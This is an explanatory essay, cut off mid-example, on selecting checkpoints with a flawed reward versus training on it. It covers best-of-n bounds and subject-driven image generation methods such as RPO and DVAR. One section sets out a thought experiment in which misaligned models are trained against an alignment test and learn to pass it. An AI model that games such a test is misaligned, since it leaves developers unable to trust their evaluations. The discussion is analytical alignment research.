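Rank all possible outputs by reward and let $u$ be an output's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If no two outputs tie and each is individually very unlikely, $u$ for a single draw is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws has the density $n u^{n-1}$ instead. The KL divergence between the two distributions, which measures how far picking has moved the outcome, is then

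$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. The best of ten draws gives 1.40 nats and the best of a thousand gives 5.91. Moving the distribution by 10 nats would take about 60,000 draws.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as the exact divergence, is an upper bound. The true value can be much lower when the model often repeats the same outputs. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. They also showed that the best of $n$ draws beats a single fresh draw at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 91% for ten draws.

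A simpler version of the limit holds for any way of picking among $n$ independent draws. If a kind of output has probability $p$ in one draw, the chance that it appears among the $n$ draws is at most $np$, so the chance that the developer picks it is also at most $np$. For example, if one output in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward, the best of ten will be such an output at most 1% of the time.

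Gradient training has no such cap. Each update can make a rewarded kind of output more likely, and these increases can accumulate. With enough steps, an output that began with a probability of one in a million can become the usual one. A KL penalty discourages this but sets no fixed limit. This difference in caps is the main theoretical reason to expect less over-optimisation from choosing checkpoints with a flawed reward than from training on it.

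### Resampling against a test, or training against it

A 2025 thought experiment applies the same contrast to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of them work. The developer also has an alignment test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Any misaligned model that fails the test needs only a small change to its weights to pass.

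Suppose the developer trains a model with a random idea from the list, tests it at the end, and throws it away if it fails. Out of 100 such models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a $9/18$, or 50%, chance of being aligned. Because 18% of models pass, the developer needs five or six attempts on average.

Now suppose the training loss includes a penalty for failing the test. Gradient descent will probably find the small change that lets a misaligned model pass. Nearly every model then passes, aligned or not, and the chance of alignment stays at about 10%.

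The 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a judgement about where gradient descent is likely to go. Training could also push some models towards real alignment, which would raise the 10%. The calculation still shows that a test can lose its value as evidence when developers train against it, even if it keeps that value when they use it only to accept or reject finished models.

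Good ideas may be rarer and tests weaker than this. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of alignment by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, a passing model has only a 2% chance of being aligned. Seven such tests would raise the probability from 1% to 56% if their errors were independent. But a misaligned model that passes one test may well pass similar ones, so seven real tests would probably raise it less.

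The ideas on the list come from people who read the same work and share many assumptions, so they may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass either way, so resampling until a pass gives a 10% chance of alignment, the same as having no test. However, the chance depends on how many failures came before the pass. It is 50% after no failures, 10% after one, and about 1% after two.

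One reply to this objection is that testing still has some value, because some ideas are surely better than others even if alignment is generally easy or generally hard. That seems right, but the developer should still treat each failure as evidence against every idea on the list. A good test may be more useful for deciding which ideas to abandon than for picking one that passed.

**Adaptive search.** Developers look at earlier scores and try more of what scored well instead of drawing ideas at random. This makes selection somewhat more like training. According to Mania and colleagues, the error from reusing a test set of size $n$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ for $k$ models fixed in advance, while adaptive search can raise it to about $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from ten models to a thousand multiplies the first expression by 1.7 and the second by 10.

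In practice the damage has been much smaller than this worst case. After years of heavy reuse of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, researchers built new test sets for both. Accuracy fell, but models that did better on the old tests generally did better on the new ones too. Defenders of the thought experiment can fairly say that selection in machine learning has mostly worked. But the researchers followed the original procedure closely when they built the new sets, so the comparison mainly shows that earlier work had not exploited the noise in one sample. An alignment test that misaligned models can learn to pass is biased, and a second test built the same way would share that bias.

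**Proxies that belong in training.** Holding a test back preserves its value as evidence, but using it in training might produce more aligned models to begin with. Both effects enter the final odds:

$$\text{odds after passing} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds before the test}.$$

In the original example, the likelihood ratio is 9 and the prior odds of alignment are 1 to 9, so a passing model has even odds of being aligned. Suppose training on the test raised the share of aligned models to 40% but lowered the likelihood ratio to 2. A passing model would then have a 57% probability of being aligned, so training on the test would be better. If the ratio fell to 1, the probability would be 40%, and holding the test back would be better.

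Which case applies depends on the test. Early training on a proxy might help if a weak model cannot yet fake the desired behaviour and its values are still easy to change. It might do harm if the proxy penalises the wrong thing, such as honest admissions of mistakes. Cost also matters, since few organisations could afford to discard five very expensive models for each one they keep. The thought experiment gives a good reason to keep some tests out of training, but it doesn't show that every useful test should be kept out.

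### Ten checkpoints are not ten ideas

Several of these assumptions fail when the candidates are checkpoints of a single run. The checkpoints share starting weights, training data and loss, so they resemble the correlated list more than the independent one. If the training recipe is wrong, for example because every caption omits the sofa, saving more checkpoints will not produce a sound one. And if one checkpoint gets a high reward it doesn't deserve, its neighbour probably will too, so a second high score adds little evidence.

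The checkpoints also don't come from one fixed distribution, so the bound of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats no longer applies, but a weaker one does. Compared with keeping a random checkpoint from the same run, selecting among $k$ checkpoints can make any outcome at most $k$ times as likely, which limits the divergence to $\log k$, or 2.30 nats for ten checkpoints. This keeps selection from making rare failures common when $k$ is small, but it does little to limit failures that are already common. If five of ten checkpoints copy the photographs, a reward that favours copies can pick one every time, because that only doubles the probability of keeping such a checkpoint and the bound allows a tenfold increase.

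In a fine-tuning run, the order of the checkpoints helps the developer interpret the scores, whereas nothing distinguishes the ideas in the thought experiment before the test. Early checkpoints tend to have learned too little and late ones tend to copy, so an isolated high score between two low ones is more likely to be noise than a broad peak is.

Another difference is that the thought experiment accepts any model above a threshold, while checkpoint selection usually takes the highest-scoring one. If several checkpoints pass a reasonable threshold and the reward scores copying too highly, the top checkpoint may rank first because of that error. In that case, a developer might do better to keep the earliest checkpoint that passes the threshold.

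The argument also assumes that training has not already used the measure that selects the checkpoint. When the same reward is used both to train the model and to select the checkpoint, as in Miao and colleagues' method, the cap on selection does not limit how far gradient descent has already exploited the reward's errors.

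## Experiment: a reward that picks the checkpoint in subject-driven image generation

Subject-driven image generation means drawing a particular subject, such as a dog, backpack or toy, in new scenes. Miao and colleagues tested reward-based checkpoint selection on this task with a method called Reward Preference Optimization (RPO). RPO uses a reward both to train the model and to choose the checkpoint, and the experiment includes runs with each use removed to show how much each contributes. RPO modifies DreamBooth, which has its own defence against overfitting.

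### How DreamBooth limits overfitting

For the rare string [V] in DreamBooth's captions, Ruiz and colleagues use rare tokens from the model's vocabulary. They found that ordinary words such as "unique" work poorly because the model first has to detach them from their usual meaning. A random string of letters and digits is often no better, because the tokenizer may split it into single characters, which have strong associations of their own.

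The word "dog" matters too, because it lets the model use what it has already learned about dogs. In a test on five subjects, the average DINO similarity between generated pictures and the photographs was 0.744 with the right noun, 0.454 with a wrong one (such as "can" for a backpack) and 0.303 with none.

Ruiz and colleagues got the closest likenesses by fine-tuning every layer of the model, but this has two side effects. The model gradually forgets how to draw other dogs, a problem called language drift, and its pictures of this dog become less varied. Their remedy is to have the original model draw about 1,000 pictures of "a dog" before training starts, and then to train on both sets of images:

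$$L_{\text{DreamBooth}} = L(\text{photographs, "a [V] dog"}) + \mu\, L(\text{class images, "a dog"}).$$

Here $L$ is the usual denoising loss, and the weight $\mu$ is 1. Training takes about five minutes on one graphics processor.

With the class images, other members of the class looked less like the subject. Their DINO similarity to the subject's photographs fell from 0.664 to 0.493 across 15 subjects. Pictures of the subject itself became slightly more varied and showed less of the photographs' surroundings. Their similarity to the photographs also fell, from 0.712 to 0.684. A lower similarity score can therefore be a sign of less overfitting, which makes RPO's results harder to interpret.

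Training on the class images helps the model retain what dogs in general look like, but it doesn't train the model to put this particular dog on the Moon. RPO replaces the class images with a reward that measures how well a picture fits a new prompt.

### A reward with two parts

RPO scores pictures with ALIGN embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Miao and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1. For a picture $x$, a prompt $c$ and reference photographs $x^1, \dots, x^n$,

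$$\text{ALIGN-I} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\cos\!\big(f(x), f(x^i)\big)+1}{2}, \qquad \text{ALIGN-T} = \frac{\cos\!\big(f(x), g(c)\big)+1}{2},$$

where $f$ embeds images and $g$ embeds text. ALIGN-I measures similarity to the photographs, and ALIGN-T measures similarity to the prompt. The λ-Harmonic reward is their weighted harmonic mean:

$$r = \frac{1}{\dfrac{\lambda}{\text{ALIGN-I}} + \dfrac{1-\lambda}{\text{ALIGN-T}}}.$$

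The reward counts only the prompt at $\lambda = 0$ and only the photographs at $\lambda = 1$. For values in between, it is low when either part is low, like Ram and colleagues' F1 score.

Suppose checkpoint A has started to copy the photographs, while checkpoint B is slightly less faithful to them but follows prompts better. Their plain averages are equal:

| Checkpoint | ALIGN-I | ALIGN-T | Plain average | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
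|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.720 | **0.783** |
| B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 | **0.699** | **0.737** | 0.778 |

B has the higher reward at λ = 0.3 and 0.5, but A, the more overfitted checkpoint, has the higher reward at λ = 0.7. The ranking switches at about λ = 0.66.

Miao and colleagues illustrate the reward with a more extreme example. One picture scores 0.9 for matching the photographs and 0.01 for matching the prompt, and another scores 0.7 and 0.21. The plain average is 0.455 for both, but the harmonic mean at λ = 0.5 is 0.020 for the first and 0.323 for the second. These scores are unrealistic, because a text score of 0.01 requires a cosine similarity of −0.98, meaning the picture and the prompt have almost opposite embeddings. In their results, the average cosine similarity between pictures and prompts, measured with CLIP, a similar network, is around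 0.3, which would be 0.65 on the rescaled range. With scores like that, the harmonic mean differs from the plain average by only a few hundredths.

### Training on the prompt, selecting on both

RPO's training loss is the sum of a similarity loss and a preference loss:

$$L_{\text{RPO}} = L_{\text{sim}} + L_{\text{pref}}.$$

The similarity loss is the ordinary denoising loss on the photographs, which leads to overfitting if used alone. For the preference loss, the original model first draws four pictures for each of eight new prompts, such as the [V] dog on the Moon. That makes 32 pictures, about 3% of the number DreamBooth uses. RPO then pairs these pictures with reference photographs and draws a random winner for each pair. The photograph wins with probability

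$$P(\text{photograph wins}) = \frac{e^{r_{\text{ref}}}}{e^{r_{\text{ref}}} + e^{r_{\text{gen}}}},$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ and $r_{\text{gen}}$ are the rewards of the photograph and the generated picture for the new prompt. During training λ is 0, so these rewards measure only the fit to the prompt. A photograph of a dog on a sofa fits "on the Moon" badly, so it should lose more often than it wins.

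The preference loss uses these results to adjust the model. Let $e_{\text{base}}$ and $e_\theta$ be the squared errors that the original and the fine-tuned model make when they predict the noise in an image, given the new prompt. The quantity

$$\ell = \big[e_{\text{base}}(\text{ref}) - e_\theta(\text{ref})\big] - \big[e_{\text{base}}(\text{gen}) - e_\theta(\text{gen})\big]$$

measures how much more fine-tuning has improved the model on the photograph than on the generated picture. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\ell)$ if the photograph won and $-\log\sigma(-\ell)$ if it lost, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. When photographs mostly lose, the loss discourages the model from learning to produce the sofa in response to the Moon prompt.

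As written, though, the formula makes the choice of winner close to random. If the photograph has a text score of 0.55 and the generated picture 0.65, a large difference on this scale, the photograph still wins 47.5% of the time. Since both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the higher-scoring image can never win more than about 73% of the time. This may be one reason the preference loss adds so little.

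The choice of λ in training still affects the final pictures. When Miao and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.3, the photographs began to score higher for resembling one another. The final pictures became more similar to the photographs but followed the prompts less well.

λ has to be above zero when selecting checkpoints, because the generic dog on the Moon would otherwise score very well, and its default is 0.3. Training continues to step 400 whichever of the ten checkpoints the reward selects, so the saving over DreamBooth's 1,000 steps comes from the shorter run, not from the reward.

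### What selection changed

The test set is DreamBench, which Ruiz and colleagues built for DreamBooth. It contains 30 subjects, of which 21 are objects and 9 are live animals or pets, with 25 prompts for each. Most of the prompts put the subject in a new setting, and others add clothing or change a property such as its colour. With four pictures per prompt, each method produces 3,000 pictures. Three scores summarise them:

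- **DINO** is the average cosine similarity between the DINO embeddings of the generated pictures and those of the real photographs.
- **CLIP-I** is the same average with CLIP embeddings.
- **CLIP-T** is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each picture and its prompt.

Miao and colleagues also report the 0.3-Harmonic, which is the λ-Harmonic reward at λ = 0.3. They trained models with and without the preference loss, and with and without checkpoint selection:

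| Preference loss | Checkpoint selection | DINO | CLIP-I | CLIP-T | 0.3-Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.695 | 0.852 | 0.285 | 0.660 ± 0.016 |
| Yes | No | 0.688 | 0.845 | 0.296 | 0.663 ± 0.014 |
| No | Yes | 0.575 | 0.799 | 0.323 | 0.672 ± 0.013 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.581 | 0.798 | 0.329 | 0.673 ± 0.013 |

Checkpoint selection accounted for most of the improvement. Alone, it raised the 0.3-Harmonic from 0.660 to 0.672, and adding the preference loss raised it by another 0.001. The preference loss improved CLIP-T somewhat more, by 0.011 without selection and 0.006 with it, but selection alone raised CLIP-T by 0.038.

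The total gain in the 0.3-Harmonic, 0.013, is about one standard deviation, but these standard deviations do not measure the uncertainty of the averages. According to the checklist in Miao and colleagues' conference paper, they are taken over all prompts and subjects, so they mainly show that some subjects and prompts are harder than others. Even if all of that spread came from differences between the 30 subjects, the standard error of the gap between two averages would be only about 0.004. By that rough estimate, the 0.012 gain from selection is probably real, while the extra 0.001 from the preference loss could easily be chance.

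The rise in the 0.3-Harmonic is less impressive because that score was used to select the checkpoints. CLIP-T is better evidence because it is computed with CLIP rather than ALIGN, though the two networks are similar enough to share some mistakes.

DINO, in contrast, fell from 0.695 to 0.581 with the full method. Miao and colleagues suggest that the reward favours pictures that match the meaning of the prompt, so some of the subject's unique features are lost. Part of the fall could also be desirable, because DINO also drops when a copied sofa disappears from the picture. Later experiments confirm that copying can raise similarity scores.

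A human preference study gives some idea of how visible a drop of this size might be. Ruiz and colleagues had 72 people compare DreamBooth with Textual Inversion, a method that learns a new word for the subject and leaves the image generator unchanged. People preferred DreamBooth 68% to 22% for likeness to the subject and 81% to 12% for fit to the prompt. The corresponding gaps were about 0.1 in DINO and 0.05 in CLIP-T, so Ruiz and colleagues concluded that differences of that size matter to people.

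By that measure, RPO's loss of likeness at λ = 0.3 is at least as noticeable as its improvement in following prompts. RPO's DINO score of 0.581 is close to the 0.569 of Textual Inversion, the method that people judged much worse at capturing the subject. But the measure comes from a single comparison, and we can't tell from it whether RPO scores lower because the dog is less accurate or because the sofa is missing. Miao and colleagues' tables contain only automatic scores, so we can't tell from them either.

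The spread of the DINO scores also grew, from 0.077 to 0.113. This may be because selection kept checkpoints for some subjects from before the model had learned those subjects properly, while other subjects' scores fell only slightly.

### Better checkpoints, or only earlier ones

The experiment compares selected checkpoints with the last one, which is a weak baseline. Miao and colleagues found that the model tends to overfit within 200 steps, so its best checkpoint comes well before step 400. In their backpack example, the reward is low at step 80, when the image does not yet resemble the backpack, and low again at step 400, when the image resembles the reference photographs too closely and ignores the prompt.

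Almost any earlier checkpoint would therefore follow prompts better and resemble the photographs less. The results show this pattern, which even a crude selection signal could produce. A model can reach a high CLIP-T score without learning the subject at all. When Miao and colleagues dropped the similarity loss and trained on preferences alone, CLIP-T rose to 0.334, higher than in any row of the table above, but DINO fell sharply to 0.338.

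RPO's published results do not compare its reward-based selection with a fixed earlier step, so they do not measure the benefit of choosing a step for each subject. Using step 160 for every subject, for example, might produce much the same average scores as RPO. The reward would then be useful mainly for finding a good step number once. Choosing separately may still help, since Zeng and colleagues found that the best DreamBooth checkpoint depended on the object.

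### The weight decides how early to stop

Changing λ changes which checkpoint is selected, and Miao and colleagues tried three values. They also replaced the harmonic mean with a weighted arithmetic mean, $\lambda\,\text{ALIGN-I} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{ALIGN-T}$.

It helps to put all six versions on one scale. Each version implies an exchange rate: the amount of image similarity that is worth as much as 0.01 of text similarity. For the arithmetic mean, that amount is $0.01 \times (1-\lambda)/\lambda$. The harmonic mean multiplies it by $(\text{ALIGN-I}/\text{ALIGN-T})^2$, which is 1.96 for scores halfway between those of checkpoints A and B. The table below uses that value and runs from the heaviest weight on the prompt to the lightest:

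| Selection signal | Image similarity worth 0.01 of text similarity | DINO | CLIP-I | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic, λ = 0.3 | 0.046 | 0.581 | 0.798 | 0.329 |
| Arithmetic, λ = 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.638 | 0.823 | 0.318 |
| Harmonic, λ = 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.652 | 0.833 | 0.314 |
| Arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.702 | 0.857 | 0.295 |
| Harmonic, λ = 0.7 | 0.008 | 0.679 | 0.850 | 0.304 |
| Arithmetic, λ = 0.7 | 0.004 | 0.678 | 0.851 | 0.299 |
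| None (last checkpoint) | – | 0.688 | 0.845 | 0.296 |

The rate at which each reward trades one score for the other explains most of the differences. The arithmetic mean at λ = 0.3 gives almost the same results as the harmonic mean at λ = 0.5 because the two weight text similarity about equally. Miao and colleagues present the harmonic mean as better because it is more sensitive to the lower score. Since the text score is nearly always the lower one, this sensitivity has much the same practical effect as giving the prompt more weight. A developer could probably get a similar result from an arithmetic mean with a smaller λ.

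When the reward puts little weight on the prompt, as the arithmetic mean does at λ = 0.5 or 0.7, selecting a checkpoint gives about the same scores as keeping the last one, presumably because the selected checkpoint is usually a late one. Reward-based selection therefore prevents overfitting only if the reward penalises overfitting enough to outweigh the gain in similarity that comes with it.

The lower rows do not fully follow this order. With the arithmetic mean, DINO falls from 0.702 to 0.678 as λ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, although the selected pictures should be at least as close to the photographs. If the checkpoints and their scores were fixed, raising λ could never lead to a checkpoint with a lower ALIGN-I. The drop must come from differences between training runs, different prompts in selection and testing, or disagreement between ALIGN and DINO. Whatever the cause, it suggests that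 small differences in these tables, including the 0.006 difference in CLIP-T from the preference loss, deserve little trust.

With this reward, the developer chooses a value of λ instead of a number of steps. A good λ may carry over from a dog to a backpack better than a good step number does, because it reflects what the developer wants rather than how fast the model learns a particular subject. But the developer still has to decide how much likeness to give up for a better fit to the prompt.

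### Where the headline figures come from

RPO's headline scores are 0.833 for CLIP-I and 0.314 for CLIP-T, both the highest in the comparison. These scores use λ = 0.5, as Miao and colleagues' slides also state, whereas the ablation uses the paper's default of 0.3.

| Method | Image generator | DINO | CLIP-I | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | Stable Diffusion | 0.668 | 0.803 | 0.305 |
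| DreamBooth | Imagen | 0.696 | 0.812 | 0.306 |
| SuTI | Imagen | 0.741 | 0.819 | 0.304 |
| RPO, λ = 0.5 | Stable Diffusion | 0.652 | 0.833 | 0.314 |

SuTI is a model that learned from half a million subject-specific models, so that it can draw a new subject without further training.

Of the three values of λ tested, only 0.5 lets RPO beat DreamBooth on both CLIP scores with the same image generator. At λ = 0.3, RPO's CLIP-I is 0.798, just below DreamBooth's 0.803, and at λ = 0.7 its CLIP-T is 0.304, just below DreamBooth's 0.305. Miao and colleagues compared the three values on DreamBench, the same benchmark they used for the headline figures. Choosing among only three values leaves little room for luck, and a value near 0.5 would probably have done about as well. Still, the claim to beat DreamBooth on both CLIP scores depends on λ, and at λ = 0.5 RPO has the lower DINO score.

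Another weakness of the comparison with DreamBooth is that the DreamBooth figures appear to be copied from Ruiz and colleagues rather than measured again, since they match the published ones to the third decimal. Part of the 0.030 lead in CLIP-I could come from a different version of Stable Diffusion or different image-generation settings. The runs within the ablation are better evidence about checkpoint selection because they share a setup.

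It is also unclear which prompts decided the winning checkpoints. The paper lists the eight training prompts and describes the 25 test prompts per subject, but it does not say which ones were used for validation. The instructions that Miao and colleagues published with their code set λ to 0.5 but don't name the prompts either. There are three possibilities:

- If they used the training prompts, the preference loss had already adjusted the model to them, so the scores may be a poor guide to new prompts. The reported results would still be fair.
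- If they used DreamBench's own prompts, the reported scores contain some selection bias.
- If they used a separate set, neither problem arises.

The selection bias would be small in any case. With 25 prompts per checkpoint and a spread of about 0.013 between prompts, the noise in a checkpoint's average reward would be about 0.0026. Picking the best of ten equally good checkpoints would overstate the 0.3-Harmonic by about 0.004 at most, a third of the gain from selection. The true figure is probably lower, because the checkpoints are not equally good and their errors are correlated. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but knowing the prompts would still help anyone repeating the experiment.

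### The sofa stays

Average scores may not show what the pictures look like. In Miao and colleagues' sofa example, the model selected at λ = 0.7 reproduces the photographs instead of following the prompts. The model selected at λ = 0.5 follows the prompts and produces varied pictures, but all of them contain a sofa. At λ = 0.3, the pictures are even more varied, and Miao and colleagues say such a low value can remove the background. However, the subject looks somewhat less like it does in the photographs.

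ALIGN-I makes this likely because it averages the similarity to all the photographs, so anything they share raises the score, whether it is the dog's face or the furniture. The reward has no term that distinguishes the subject from the background. A lower λ reduces the influence of both, which is why the sofa and some of the likeness disappear together.

The sofa remains at λ = 0.5, which is a serious limitation of the headline setting. The benchmark averages can also be misleading. At λ = 0.7, RPO has higher DINO and CLIP-I scores than DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion and almost the same CLIP-T score, so a reader who saw only the averages might pick this setting as the best of the three, but Miao and colleagues describe it as overfitted.

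They also show failures of the finished method. A backpack placed in front of a blue house changes colour and acquires a pattern of houses. A cross between a chow chow and a tiger comes out wrong, perhaps because the combination is unusual. For a prompt about the Sahara Desert, the model produces an image like its training photographs, possibly because the sand looks like the bed sheets in them. Ruiz and colleagues had already seen the same three kinds of failure in DreamBooth: a subject that takes on features of its surroundings, a setting the model cannot draw, and images that resemble the training photographs when the new scene is similar to the original one.

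The desert case is hard to catch when checkpoints are selected by average reward. A checkpoint can follow 24 prompts well and copy the photographs on the 25th, and its average will barely change. To catch this, the developer would have to check the lowest scores as well as the average, and include some prompts that resemble the original setting, where copying is most likely. Even then, ALIGN-T might not flag the picture, because if the image generator confuses bed sheets with sand, ALIGN may too.

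## Experiments: other stopping rules for images, and scores that reward copying

Selecting checkpoints with a reward is slow because the model has to generate new pictures for every score. In *Is This Loss Informative?*, Voronov, Khoroshikh and colleagues (2023) stopped Textual Inversion runs when the CLIP similarity between the generated pictures and the photographs levelled off. A run took 9.6 minutes on average, but training took only about two of those minutes. They looked for a stopping signal that doesn't require generating pictures.

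### Making the training loss readable

The training loss requires no extra computation, but in these runs it fluctuates from step to step with no visible trend. Voronov and colleagues traced this to the randomness in each step: the photograph and its crop, the caption, the noise, the noise level and a random element in the image encoder.

The noise level affects the loss most. Suppose the loss is 0.4 at a low noise level, where the noise is faint and hard to predict, and 0.02 at a high one. If fine-tuning lowers both by a tenth, the loss at either level changes by at most 0.04, while switching between the levels changes it by 0.38. Averaging doesn't help much. When Voronov and colleagues drew new noise levels for each evaluation, the loss curve stayed unreadable even with batches of 512.

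Their remedy is to draw eight inputs once, at the start, and keep everything about them fixed. Training continues on fresh random batches, but after each step the developer also computes the loss on the fixed batch. This loss falls and then flattens at about the time the generated pictures stop getting closer to the photographs. The rule, called DVAR, stops the run when

$$\frac{\text{variance of the last } N \text{ fixed-batch losses}}{\text{variance of all of them so far}} < \alpha.$$

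Voronov and colleagues tested it on 48 subjects with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and three methods. DreamBooth-LoRA trains small added matrices instead of the whole network, and Custom Diffusion retrains only some of the weights that connect the text to the image. Each cell gives the original recipe first and DVAR second:

| Method | Steps | Minutes | DINO | CLIP-T, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 6,100 → 566 | 27.0 → 3.1 | 0.635 → 0.566 | 0.209 → 0.227 |
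| DreamBooth-LoRA | 1,000 → 665 | 7.8 → 4.9 | 0.721 → 0.577 | 0.203 → 0.238 |
| Custom Diffusion | 500 → 348 | 6.5 → 3.4 | 0.475 → 0.454 | 0.258 → 0.259 |

The time saved is large, though part of it comes from skipping the pictures that the original recipes generate during training. The loss of likeness is harder to judge. People rated the DVAR pictures at least as close to the subject in 68% of comparisons for DreamBooth-LoRA and 42% for Textual Inversion. For fit to the prompt, the figures were 91% and 78%. These percentages count ties in DVAR's favour, so they make it look better than counting only outright preferences would.

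Miao and colleagues left open whether choosing a step for each subject beats using one good step for all, and the same experiment offers some evidence. With Textual Inversion, runs stopped by CLIP similarity had nearly the same DINO score as runs of a fixed 850 steps (0.590 and 0.591) and a better text score (0.233 against 0.219). With DreamBooth-LoRA, the advantage in text score over a fixed 367 steps was only 0.006, and with Custom Diffusion there was none. DVAR did not clearly beat a fixed number of steps with any of the three methods. Choosing per subject can therefore help, but a good fixed number gets most of the benefit. The developer still has to find that number, which Voronov and colleagues did by first running the CLIP-based rule on all the subjects.

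DVAR also cannot detect overfitting, because its fixed batch consists of training photographs. In a test on nine subjects, when the fixed-batch loss was lower, the pictures tended to be closer to the photographs (loss and similarity had a correlation of about −0.6) and to fit new prompts less well (loss and prompt fit had a correlation of 0.5). The rule limits copying only because it stops training at the first plateau.

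### A dip in the middle of the run

Image quality may improve again after it plateaus or falls. *Exploring Diffusion Models' Corruption Stage in Few-Shot Fine-tuning* (2024) describes fine-tuning runs on a few images in which fidelity first improves, then worsens as noisy patterns appear in the generated images, and later recovers. The paper attributes this "corruption stage" to the narrow distribution learned from so few examples. Its remedy is a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for a weight rather than a single one.

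Suppose fidelity peaks at step 400, falls until step 700 and climbs to a new high at step 1,200, and the developer scores a checkpoint every 100 steps. With a patience of three, the run stops at step 700 and returns the checkpoint from step 400. With a patience of ten, it continues past the dip and returns the checkpoint from step 1,200. In Prechelt's experiments, more patience led to slightly better networks. Here, more patience could easily do harm, because by step 1,200 the model has had three times as long to overfit, and producing clean copies does not in itself lower a fidelity score. Stopping when patience runs out and keeping the last weights, as Keras does by default, is the worst choice because it returns a model from the middle of the corruption.

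The corruption stage might also explain an odd result in Voronov and colleagues' experiments. DreamBooth-LoRA runs of exactly 500 and 1,000 steps both had DINO scores above 0.70, but the DVAR runs, which averaged 665 steps, scored 0.577, with twice the spread between subjects. DVAR may have stopped some subjects during a temporary dip in their scores. This is a guess, but stopping too early can't easily explain the result.

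Both findings are now mostly of historical interest because they concern training a model separately for each subject. Newer systems such as UNO and FLUX.1 Kontext take the reference picture as an input and don't need to be trained on each subject. But their developers still have to choose between checkpoints and compare finished models, and the standard measures are still CLIP and DINO similarity to the reference.

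### Similarity scores and the copying gain

*Beyond Copy-Paste* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether such scores distinguish likeness from copying. It studied seven models that generate video of a given subject. In the usual evaluation, a model generates a video from reference pictures and a prompt, and the score measures how closely the subject resembles those same pictures. A model can therefore score well by pasting the reference into the video.

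Wang, Deng and colleagues instead set tasks where the known answer was footage of the subject that they had not given the model as a reference.

- **Recovery.** They took 100 products from Amazon, each with photographs and a demonstration video, such as a backpack being opened. They mixed noise into the encoded video until noise made up 97% of the mixture, then had the model restore it using the product photographs as references.
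- **New viewpoint.** They took 100 scanned objects and shifted the pixels of one picture to where they would appear to a moving camera. The model had to fill in the surfaces that the picture did not show, using three references from other angles.

In both tasks, the score is the similarity between the model's video and the true footage, averaged over two embedding networks. Each model did each task twice, first with references that differ from the target and then with target frames themselves as references. The difference is the copying gain:

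$$\text{copying gain} = S_{\text{target frames as references}} - S_{\text{separate references}}.$$

Everything else stays the same, so the gain measures how much a model benefits when the answer is there to copy. The last two columns below average the two tasks:

| Model | Conventional score | Score with separate references | Copying gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VACE-14B | 0.739 | 0.789 | 0.104 |
| SkyReels-A2-14B | 0.728 | 0.771 | 0.086 |
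| Kaleido-14B | 0.694 | 0.772 | 0.066 |
| Phantom-1.3B | 0.685 | 0.805 | 0.065 |
| VACE-1.3B | 0.666 | 0.771 | 0.065 |
| MAGREF-14B | 0.644 | 0.776 | 0.062 |
| Phantom-14B | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.053 |

The conventional score ranks the models in almost the same order as copying gain does, with a correlation of 0.91. Phantom-14B ranks last by the conventional score but first by the score from separate references. In these averages, the two scores have a correlation of about −0.33, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven models.

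Seven models is a small sample, especially as two model families appear twice. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.91 is about 0.5 to 0.99. Some of the correlation also comes from the test design, because the conventional test for the scanned objects used the target view as the only reference, much like the condition in which the model could copy the answer. The correlation was still 0.84 with a similarity network trained to recognise identity, and also 0.84 with a pixel-by-pixel comparison of the viewpoint videos.

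A large gain can be legitimate, because reusing the reference is correct when it already shows what the prompt asks for. VACE-14B does this better than Phantom-14B. But some models do little more than reuse the reference. When SkyReels-A2 received the final view as a reference, its likeness was 0.845 early in the camera movement, fell to 0.823 in the middle and rose to 0.870 at the end, where the view matched the reference.

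Wang, Deng and colleagues also collected 2,000 human comparisons. The conventional scores correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences, while the scores against held-out footage correlated at between 0.77 and 0.82. This gap probably overstates the difference between the two kinds of score. In the held-out tasks, raters saw the true footage and judged likeness to it, which is close to what the score measures. In the conventional task, they also judged overall video quality and were told to prefer the video with fewer copying artefacts when the two were otherwise comparable. Even so, the conventional scores are a poor basis for selection because they had almost no relation to what people preferred.

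### Measuring copying directly

In work on generating pictures of particular people, researchers have a score for copying itself. It comes from MultiID-Bench, a benchmark published with the face generator WithAnyone in 2025. The measure needs two real photographs of the same person: the reference $r$, which the model receives, and a target $t$, which it does not. A face recognition network embeds both, along with the generated face $g$. With $\theta$ for the angle between two embeddings, the measure is

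$$\text{copy-paste} = \frac{\theta_{gt} - \theta_{gr}}{\theta_{tr}}.$$

It is 1 if the generated face matches the reference exactly and −1 if it matches the target exactly. Suppose the two photographs are 40° apart:

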